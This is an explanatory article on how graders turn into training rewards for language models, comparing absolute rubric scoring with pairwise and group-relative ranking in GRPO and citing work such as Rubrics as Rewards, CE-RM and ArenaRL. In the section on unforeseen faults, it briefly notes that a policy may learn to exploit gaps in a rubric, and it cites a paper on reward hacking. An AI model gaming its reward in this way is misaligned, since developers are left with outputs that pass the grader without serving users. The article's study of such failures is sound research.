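# Absolute and relative reward evaluation in reinforcement learning for open-ended reasoning tasks

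## How a grade becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at solving problems or writing what a reader needs. The language model being trained is the *policy*, its action is a piece of text, and the score is the *reward*.

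When a task has a known answer, such as a sum, a short program can check the output and assign the reward. Open-ended reasoning tasks, such as writing a travel plan, a research report or medical advice, need a grader instead, because many different outputs would do and telling a good one from a poor one takes judgement. The grader can grade each output alone, on a fixed scale or against a fixed list of criteria (absolute evaluation), or compare outputs with one another (relative evaluation).

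Researchers disagree about whether absolute or relative grades make better rewards. The debate is easily muddled because a training system has four places where a grade can be absolute or relative, and designers often mix the two.

### One training step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained a language model on travel requests constrained by budget, time windows, travelling party and personal taste. A user might want a day out in an unfamiliar city on a tight budget, with a train to catch at seven and a grandmother who cannot walk far.

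The request is the prompt. The policy answers it several times, and the plans differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. These plans form a *group*. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight when they compared ranking methods, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics problems, drew 64 outputs per question. A grader gives each plan a reward. The algorithm then turns each reward into an *advantage*, a number that sets how strongly training should make that plan more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). Finally, the update shifts the policy's parameters accordingly, and the cycle starts again with a new prompt.

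In the simplest version, every token (a word or part of a word) in a plan receives the whole plan's advantage, so if a good itinerary includes one terrible restaurant, the update reinforces that choice too. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits the gain from changing any token's probability in a single update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

Grading is easy with a *verifiable reward*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics: the reward is 1 if the output's answer is equivalent to the known answer, and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests can determine the reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of rule needs problems with known answers and often gives only one verdict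 at the end, without showing which step went wrong.

A program could check parts of the travel plan, such as whether the prices total less than the budget, but a plan that passes every such check can still give the traveler a miserable day.

### The question put to the grader

The first choice is what question to ask the grader. The grader may be a person or a *judge*, a language model that grades outputs, often with written reasons. Either can use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, such as "leaves enough time to reach the station", that are often weighted.

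*Pointwise* grading evaluates one output at a time. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for creative writing and roleplay. Each component of its reward system reads a single response and scores it, checks it against a checklist or deducts points for particular flaws. *Pairwise* grading compares two outputs and picks the better one, while *listwise* grading evaluates a whole set together. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a listwise judge that reads a principle in plain language, a prompt and a set of responses, then scores each response and ranks them from best to worst.

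The formats differ a good deal in how much grading they require. Grading eight travel plans takes eight readings in the pointwise format, one long reading in the listwise format, and 28 readings in the pairwise format if the grader compares every plan with every other.

Absolute and relative evaluation also overlap. The judge in *ArenaRL* reads two plans side by side and then gives each its own quality score. Yu and colleagues' judge assigns both scores and ranks. A numeric score therefore doesn't prove that the evaluation was absolute, because if the grader also saw another output, the score may depend on that output.

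Showing a grader several outputs at once introduces *position bias*, a tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. Pointwise grading avoids this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) randomized the order when people compared models for the final evaluation. Zhang and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order swapped and add up the scores. They claim that this eliminates the bias. It does if coming first adds the same number of points in both readings, but if it adds more for some plans than for others, some bias remains in the total. The swap also doubles the number of readings for the full set of pairs, from 28 to 56.

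*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could compare two things far more consistently than they could score them, and later work tends to repeat this as the reason for using comparisons. The people in that study compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, so it is unclear how far the finding carries over to two ten-page reports. Comparisons also don't eliminate disagreement. The 2019 paper reports that its own researchers, when each chose the best of four texts, agreed only about 60% of the time.

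### The loss that trains the reward model

People are too slow to grade every output in a training run, so designers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a *reward model* to predict how good an output is from them. Fitting the model means minimizing a quantity called the *loss*, which can also be relative or absolute.

The standard relative choice rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

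$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two outputs for the same prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for them, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the grader prefers $A$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $A$ scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

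Fitting means raising the probability that the formula gives to the choices people actually made. If $r_w$ is the score of the output the grader preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other one, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

which shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

Both formulas depend only on the gap $r_A - r_B$, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Since both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss would also stay the same if we added 100 to the scores of all plans for Rome and subtracted 100 from the scores of all plans for Oslo. A reward model trained with this loss learns which Rome plan is better, but the comparisons don't determine whether any of the Rome plans are good.

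The absolute alternative is regression. Graders supply a target score $\hat{s}$ for each output, the model predicts a score $s$, and the loss is the average of $(s - \hat{s})^2$. This loss determines the absolute level of the scores, as long as the graders use their scale consistently over time.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from total rewards, using artificial labels generated from each task's known true reward. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better. They suggest this is probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were harder to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. The test is informative about fitting, but it cannot support their point about human consistency because no human gave the labels.

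Some systems skip this stage by prompting an existing language model to act as judge, which leaves no reward model to train and no loss to choose. Yu and colleagues did train their judge, and they combined the two approaches by rewarding it both for ranking responses correctly and for giving scores close to the reference scores.

### What the grader returns during training

A reward model trained on comparisons can score a single output without comparing it to another. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes this as the most common arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model first learns to tell chosen texts from rejected ones, then returns a single value for each text while the policy trains.

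InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, is the clearest example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model was trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, it took one prompt and one response and produced one number. That number had the form of an absolute grade, although the labelers' rankings and the loss were both relative.

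The form of an InstructGPT reward is a little misleading because it looks like an absolute score. The loss did not fix a zero point, so the developers shifted all scores to make responses written by the labelers average zero. A reward of 1.5 therefore indirectly reflects how a response compares with other responses, while a rubric score of 8 out of 10 reflects how well it meets written criteria.

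A grader can also compare outputs without scoring them. Liu and colleagues describe pairwise reward models that take in two outputs and return only the preferred one. The training algorithm still needs a number for each output, which can be, for instance, the share of comparisons that output wins or its final rank in a tournament.

### How rewards become advantages

Suppose the grader gives four travel plans 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of ten. An algorithm that used these grades directly would make all four plans more likely, even the worst, and would learn only slowly from the small differences among them. Training algorithms therefore usually subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's usual grade on the prompt, and reinforce only responses that score above it.

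Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network, which learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and so costs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the rest of the group as the yardstick:

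$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The numerator is the output's reward minus the group's average reward. The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread around that average. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, as implementations commonly do, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

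The four plans' grades have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the plan with grade 8 more likely and the plan with grade 6 less likely, and the two plans with grade 7 have no effect. The same formula applies to verifiable rewards. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage of a correct answer is larger in magnitude because correct answers are rarer in this group.

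Grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would have given the travel plans the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each grade. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on an output's value relative to the other outputs for the same prompt.

This does less damage than it might seem to, at least if the aim is to improve on each prompt separately. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in the large-sample limit, GRPO matches an idealised algorithm that knows the policy's true expected reward at every stage of training. The group average is therefore a good substitute for the baseline that PPO trains a second network to estimate. The proof concerns how efficiently training increases a given reward and doesn't address whether that reward is worth optimising.

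GRPO also fits neatly with reward models that learned from comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* remarks. The arithmetic bears this out. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes precisely that constant. (In the paper's own experiments, oddly enough, the reward model's training labels came from a rule that checked answers, so the fit was not put to much use.)

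### Mixed systems

Putting the four choices side by side shows how seldom a system is absolute or relative throughout.

| System | Question to the grader | Loss for the reward model | What the grader returns | Yardstick for the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Rank four to nine responses | Bradley–Terry, on pairs | One number per response | A learned prediction of the reward |
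| Mathematics with a verifiable reward, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Does the answer match the known one? | None | 1 or 0 | The group |
| Writing and roleplay, in Li and colleagues | Grade one response against criteria | None: an existing model judges | One number per response | The group |
| Travel plans, in Zhang and colleagues | Compare two plans under a rubric | None: an existing model judges | Scores for the pair, then a rank in the group | The group |

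The roleplay and travel-planning systems use opposing approaches to rewards, but they compute advantages with the same formula. Li and colleagues apply it to grades, while Zhang and colleagues apply it to ranks, spaced evenly from 1 for the best plan to 0 for the worst. With four plans, the ranks always give advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, no matter how much better the best plan is. Grades keep some information about the size of the gaps. For example, grades of 5, 5, 5 and 9 set one plan apart from three equal ones, whereas ranks would spread the four evenly.

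When a paper reports that relative rewards beat absolute ones under GRPO, it has usually compared two ways of asking the judge to evaluate outputs, since the policy receives a relative signal in both arms of the experiment. Absolute grading still matters because the fixed criteria determine which outputs in the group come out ahead and by how much, but the policy update does not reflect whether the whole group met the standard.

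### A short history

Comparisons came first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour, without writing a reward function for the task. Researchers had applied the approach to language models by 2019, and the InstructGPT results supported it in 2022, when labelers preferred the largest version's responses to those of its predecessor GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Work on mathematics and code then drew attention to rewards that a program can compute. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, a group-relative training method, in 2024. The method was later used on a larger scale to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it spread widely. From 2025 a growing body of work applied the same methods to tasks with no answer key. Much of it has relied on judges with rubrics, which were broad principles at first and later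 criteria written for a single prompt, as Li and colleagues recount. A smaller group of researchers returned to comparisons. Writing-Zero, a 2025 method, trained a policy on creative writing by comparing each response with a randomly chosen reference, and *ArenaRL* followed in January 2026 with travel plans and research reports.

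## The case for grading each output against a fixed standard

Researchers who favour absolute evaluation want the reward to measure whether an output does what the user needs, and they think a judge does this best by applying written criteria to one output at a time. They have in mind cases where every output in a group fails. If a traveller has a train to catch at seven and all eight plans in a group would make her miss it, a ranking will still place the least bad plan first.

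### What a fixed standard offers

Written criteria, such as "leaves half an hour to reach the station", specify what the developers want and give the reward model less to infer than a preference label, which records only that someone liked one text more than another. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons.

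Under a fixed standard, a whole group of outputs can also fail, whereas GRPO still reinforces the best of them. *CoRPO* (2025) states that if failed outputs have negative rewards, GRPO reinforces any failed output whose reward lies between the group's mean and zero. This is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most outputs fail.

Absolute grades solve this problem only if the algorithm also measures advantages from a fixed point instead of the group's mean. With a pass mark of 5, plans with grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would all get negative advantages. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests this on school mathematics problems. With groups of four, a simple rule that uses a fixed reference reached 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% for a GRPO variant that subtracts the group's mean. With groups of eight, the accuracies were closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%, because larger groups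 are less likely to contain only right or only wrong answers. The answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so it is unclear how much a pass mark would help with travel plans, where someone has to decide what counts as a pass.

A more practical argument is that pointwise grading can take fewer judge calls. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, point out that using a pairwise judge with GRPO often means comparing every pair in the group, then converting wins into scores with a rating system such as Elo. A group of 16 outputs has 120 pairs but needs only 16 pointwise calls. The saving is smaller if the judge checks each criterion in a separate call. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so 16 outputs would take 120 calls, the same as comparing every pair. Pointwise grading still scales better. With 32 outputs, it would take 240 calls, against 496 for pairwise comparison.

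If the judge and the rubric stay the same, developers can also compare scores across a training run. A rise in the average grade from 5 to 7 means that the policy now meets more of the standard, at least by the judge's assessment. The ranks that *ArenaRL* uses can't show such a rise, because every group's ranks average 0.5 however good the policy becomes. Under GRPO, this comparison helps developers monitor the run but doesn't affect the policy's updates.

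The last argument is that people can audit a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for regulated work such as finance. An expert can read the criteria before training and object to one, or grade some outputs by hand and see whether the judge agrees. During training, a developer who finds a strangely low reward can trace it to a criterion and correct the wording. A reward model trained on comparisons returns a number without a breakdown by criterion.

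An audit of this kind shows which criterion the judge marked as failed, but someone still has to check whether the judge was right. It also requires the system to compute the reward from separate marks for each criterion, and many systems, including the best-performing one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, do not.

### How Rubrics as Rewards works

Gunjal and colleagues train models on medical and science questions that come with reference answers. Before training, a strong language model writes a separate rubric for each question, based on the question and its reference answer. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for a similar number of science prompts.

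The instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a judge to check without outside knowledge. The model sorts them into four categories:

- *Essential* criteria cover critical facts and safety checks.
- *Important* criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- *Optional* criteria cover helpful style or extra depth.
- *Pitfall* criteria cover common mistakes.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria: applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 mEq. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and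 accurate use of the patient's data. An optional criterion covers interpreting one lab value, and a pitfall criterion concerns failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

During training, a judge has to turn this list into a single reward. In *explicit aggregation*, it checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

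Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a prompt with seven.

The model that writes the rubric also suggests numerical weights, but Gunjal and colleagues replaced these in their experiments with one hand-picked value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Other fields may need different values. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that an output earns credit by avoiding the mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an equivalent scheme that gives flaws negative weights and awards the weight's absolute value when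 the flaw is absent.

The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. If a response recommends 450 mEq, three times the reference dose, but does everything else right, it fails one essential criterion and gets a reward of 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, though a doctor would probably grade it much lower.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge combines the criteria itself. It reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its category labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat the wrong dose as disqualifying without anyone having to choose a weight for it. However, nobody can calculate how the judge reached its rating, so a low reward no longer shows which criterion the response failed. Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, while fixed weights offered more control and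 interpretability but could be brittle. Developers who value rubrics for being auditable may therefore have to accept a somewhat worse policy.

A verifiable reward is explicit aggregation with a single criterion. If $k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $c_1$ is a program that compares the output with the known answer, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Supporters can therefore present rubrics as an extension of the training that worked for mathematics and code. But the success in mathematics owed a lot to the reliability of the check, and a language model deciding whether a response "explains that only a partial correction is administered" is less reliable than a program comparing two numbers.

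### What the training runs found

Gunjal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, as the policy. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 responses per prompt, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions.

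One experiment compared rubrics with two simpler rewards. In the direct rating, the judge saw the prompt and the response and gave a score from 1 to 10 with no criteria. In the reference-based rating, it also saw the reference answer. Another variant applied the same four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, to every prompt.

Implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over the direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues repeat both figures in the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The gains over the reference-based rating were small but consistent. The general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the general criteria missing what a particular question required.

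HealthBench grades with rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics may score higher there for reasons that have little to do with medical ability. The multiple-choice results partly address this concern, though the improvement on them was much smaller.

A further experiment gives a better idea of where the gains come from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

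| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference-based rating | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

The direct rating is a weak baseline, since showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, closes nearly two thirds of the gap between the direct rating and the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses this reference-based rating, but the difference in the table is 0.3 percentage points. The rubrics written with the reference answer beat the reference-based rating by a more convincing 4.2 points.

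Another comparison suggests that spelling out the criteria in a rubric helps even when the model writing it isn't especially capable, and that the benefit doesn't come only from a stronger model passing its knowledge to a weaker judge. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained policy scored 31.9%, not far below the 34.2% it reached with GPT-4o's rubrics.

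The benefit also varies by judge, with no obvious pattern. In a test of four judges on medical data, the rubric added 4.7 points over the direct rating with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

None of these experiments included a judge that compared outputs from the same group. The direct rating, the main baseline in the headline results, is an absolute grade, and so is the reference-based rating as long as the reference answer stays fixed. *Rubrics as Rewards* is good evidence that a detailed standard beats a vague one, but it doesn't test whether either beats a ranking.

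### CE-RM

Hu and colleagues criticize relative evaluation more directly. They start from earlier findings that judges with high benchmark scores often provide poor rewards, which they attribute to the dominance of pairwise evaluation and to developers' neglect of the criteria. Pairwise data are easy to produce, so most judges learn to compare outputs, and many benchmarks test them on comparisons, but a training run needs a score for every output in the group. Judges also often write their criteria only after seeing the response.

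If a judge writes its criteria after seeing each response, the criteria can change from one response to the next. It might choose culture as a criterion when it sees a plan full of museums, and value for money when it sees one full of street food. If both plans get 8, the scores are hardly comparable. Hu and colleagues therefore have the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone and apply the same list, which they call *unified criteria*, to every response.

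The first test of this idea involved no training. It compared three ways of prompting Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on three benchmarks: scoring responses directly, writing criteria after seeing each response, and using unified criteria. Unified criteria beat direct scoring by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 3.1 with four and 3.2 with six. They beat criteria written after seeing the response by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Both gaps widen with the number of responses, as one would expect if shifting criteria do more harm when there are more responses to compare, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

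Hu and colleagues then trained a small judge, CE-RM-4B, with 4 billion parameters. They had no absolute scores to train it on, only pairs in which one response was chosen and the other rejected. The judge first learned the procedure by imitating about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 pairs. For each prompt, the judge wrote four sets of criteria and evaluated both responses twice under each set, always one response at a time.

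The reward for a set of criteria is the share of score comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Suppose that under one set the chosen response gets 7 and 8, and the rejected one gets 6 and 7.5. The chosen response scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the reward for the criteria is 0.75. Each evaluation is rewarded in the same way. The evaluation that gave the chosen response an 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both of the rejected response's scores, while the one that gave it a 7 gets 0.5 because 7 is higher than only one of them. Training therefore increases the likelihood of criteria that help the judge reach the right preference and of evaluations that agree with that preference.

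The resulting judge reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, but its scores are less absolute than they appear. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only the order of the scores, so, like the Bradley–Terry loss, it did not fix their level. Any meaning a score of 7 has comes from the examples the judge imitated at the start of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could calibrate the scale by adding a few responses with reliable absolute scores.

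To test the judge as a reward, they used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps on prompts drawn from a pool of 50,000. They measured the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of challenging user requests on which a strong language model acts as judge. These are the scores with groups of eight:

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
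| None (the policy before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B, a larger existing judge | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| A similar judge without unified criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The margins of error are about two points or less in most cells, so the advantage of unified criteria is probably real. This advantage is largest in creative writing, where one might expect a list of criteria to help least.

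Pointwise scores are coarse, however. CE-RM-4B scores in half-point steps, because finer steps tended to produce scores with no solid basis in the evaluation, and ties are common. Supporters of ranking regard nearly equal scores as the main weakness of pointwise judges. Averaging four evaluations of each response breaks many ties. With groups of four, this raised the creative-writing score from 42.9 to 48.0 but required four times as many evaluations.

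The training runs used only pointwise judges, so they do not test Hu and colleagues' diagnosis of pairwise evaluation. Their case against pairwise judges rests on the computation that the comparisons require. Their figures also suggest that the pairwise format can't fully explain the mismatch between benchmark scores and training results, because the mismatch appears among pointwise judges too. When tested as a pointwise judge, CompassJudger1-32B averaged 56.5 on five judge benchmarks, against 77.4 for CE-RM-4B. After training, CE-RM-4B's lead of 21 points shrank to 3 on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 10 in creative writing.

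### A rubric from a hundred expert judgements

In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard described a more specialised use of rubrics. Their policy rewrites a user's question as a search query, which a separate system uses to retrieve documents. They argue that in finance only an expert can tell whether a rewritten query is good, and that experts have little time.

Bansal and colleagues' method needs about 100 examples. Experts grade each rewritten query 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the retrieved documents answer the question, and explain their grade. The team turned these explanations into four criteria: preserving the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping the key names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the weighted sum is the rubric reward, so the aggregation is explicit and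 gives partial credit. Before training, the team checks that the judge's scores agree with the experts' grades, but this check is weaker than it could be because the judge's prompt includes sample gradings from the same 100 examples.

Part of the motivation is that a pass-or-fail reward often teaches GRPO nothing. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $G$ attempts, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

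$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a hard prompt with probability $p = 0.1$, all eight attempts in a group fail about 43% of the time. With a binary reward, every advantage in those groups is zero. A graded reward can still score a near miss higher than a hopeless attempt.

The experiment used general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset and no financial documents. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several rewards and measured how often the top three search results included a passage with the answer. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of retrieval.

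| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting at all | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval measure | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval measure plus expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The rubric's headline gain of 6 points is over the pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than sending the user's question unchanged. Compared with sending the question unchanged, the rubric's gain is about 2 points. The rubric hardly increased the number of groups with unequal rewards, so its benefit probably comes from updating the policy in a better direction.

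Some of what the policy learned also carried over to a different setting. Bansal and colleagues trained policies on the top ten results and tested them on the top three. Compared with training on the top three, the version without the rubric lost 3 points, while the versions with it lost less than half a point. Each figure comes from a single run. Two other language models, which had no part in the training and saw no rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher when the reward had included the rubric.

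This is a modest success for absolute criteria on a narrow task, where the output is one line long and much of the grading is automatic. A research report can go wrong in many more ways, and a hundred graded examples would cover a smaller share of them.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

A rubric can reward only what someone thought to include. A travel plan might meet every criterion about budget, timetable and walking distance and still recommend a restaurant that closed last year. Training makes such gaps more serious because the policy may learn to exploit them.

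Gunjal and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their pitfall criteria were meant to catch common mistakes, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate the mistakes the policy would make, and that anticipating them often takes human intuition and expertise. Longer rubrics did help in general, since those with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

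One reply is to get the criteria from experts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Training with rubrics written by people led to a slightly lower HealthBench score (34.8%) than training with rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer (35.9%), although the reference answer is also a form of expert guidance. Both scores may be overstated because HealthBench itself grades with a rubric, so a fault that its physicians didn't list isn't penalized in training or in the test. Bansal and colleagues accept that experts have blind spots and warn that the policy can inherit them.

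A better reply is to draw the criteria from outputs that the policy has already produced. Bansal and colleagues did this by asking experts to explain why particular queries had worked or failed. Their sample deliberately included queries that merely copied the user's question and queries that missed the answer, so the experts were describing faults they could see. Hu and colleagues instead let their judge add an item called "Other Point(s)" and raise or lower the score for a strength or weakness that its criteria don't cover.

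Both remedies give up some of the consistency of a fixed standard. If the judge can add a point for one response and not for another, the responses are no longer judged by quite the same criteria, which is the problem unified criteria were meant to prevent. If developers rewrite the rubric during training to cover new faults, a 7 from before the change no longer means the same as a 7 from after it. Bansal and colleagues compromise by fixing the rubric before training and proposing that experts periodically grade new examples to check whether the rubric still fits what the policy produces.

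## The case for ranking outputs against one another

Early in training, the eight travel plans in a group differ enough that almost any judge can rank them. One has the traveler miss the train, for example, and another exceeds the budget. Later, all eight may meet the main constraints and differ only in small ways, such as a long uphill walk in the afternoon. A judge that reads the plans one at a time may then give nearly all of them 8 or 9 out of 10. Supporters of relative evaluation believe the judge could still tell these plans apart if it saw two of them side by side.

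Zhang and colleagues argue in a lay summary of their work that when many candidate answers are similarly good, individual scores can be noisy and may hide the real differences. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives a similar reason for using pairwise rewards on tasks without checkable answers. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that because GRPO uses only the differences within a group, the judge should reliably pick out the better output, whether or not its scores make sense on their own.

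### Score compression

*Score compression* means that a judge gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs in a group. Zhang and colleagues, who call it discriminative collapse, treat each score as the output's true quality plus noise. The noise comes from randomness in the judge's own sampling and from irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for long answers. If the noise is independent of quality, the variances add:

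$$\sigma_{\text{group}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is the spread of scores in a group, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread in real quality, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the spread due to noise. As the policy improves and its outputs become more similar, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ shrinks, but the noise remains.

Compressing scores into a narrow range does little harm by itself, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 give the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8, from −1.41 to +1.41. But the division also amplifies noise in the scores. If the plan that scored 0.86 was just lucky, training reinforces it as strongly as if it were clearly the best.

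To measure the noise, Zhang and colleagues took outputs for an example prompt from a training run. They scored each output once to find the spread within the group, then scored each one repeatedly to see how much its own score varied. The noise was about as large as the spread. Because the spread from a single round of scoring already includes noise, if the two are equal, noise accounts for all of the spread and none of it reflects real differences between outputs. But this is only one example of a pointwise judge failing, and *ArenaRL* gives no matching measurement for its pairwise judge, so the result doesn't show that comparisons do better.

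*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested both formats by having a judge repeat its grading four times on 500 prompts with eight outputs each. The average variance of an output's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored outputs separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how far apart each format placed different outputs, since a judge that gave every output the same reward would have a variance of zero.

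Accuracy is a better test of an evaluation method than stability. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used tasks whose true reward was known and found that two language-model judges ordered pairs of outputs more accurately when they compared the outputs than when they scored each one. The stronger judge, Flash, was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Flash's scores clustered at two values, with 274 descriptions receiving 0 and 731 receiving 9, so about half the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them. Using a more capable judge therefore doesn't necessarily prevent score compression. Both judges were only modestly accurate, which the paper attributes largely to a mismatch between the goal they were given and the reward used to check them.

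### Writing-Zero

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied pairwise rewards to creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Their judge reads a request and two responses. It starts with general writing principles and adds some that suit the request and the two responses, which might be warmth and brevity for a birthday message to a grandmother. It then writes a critique and scores each response from 0 to 10.

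Hu and colleagues object to judges that choose their criteria after seeing the response. This objection is weaker for pairwise comparison because the judge applies the same criteria to both responses, although the criteria can still change from one pair to the next.

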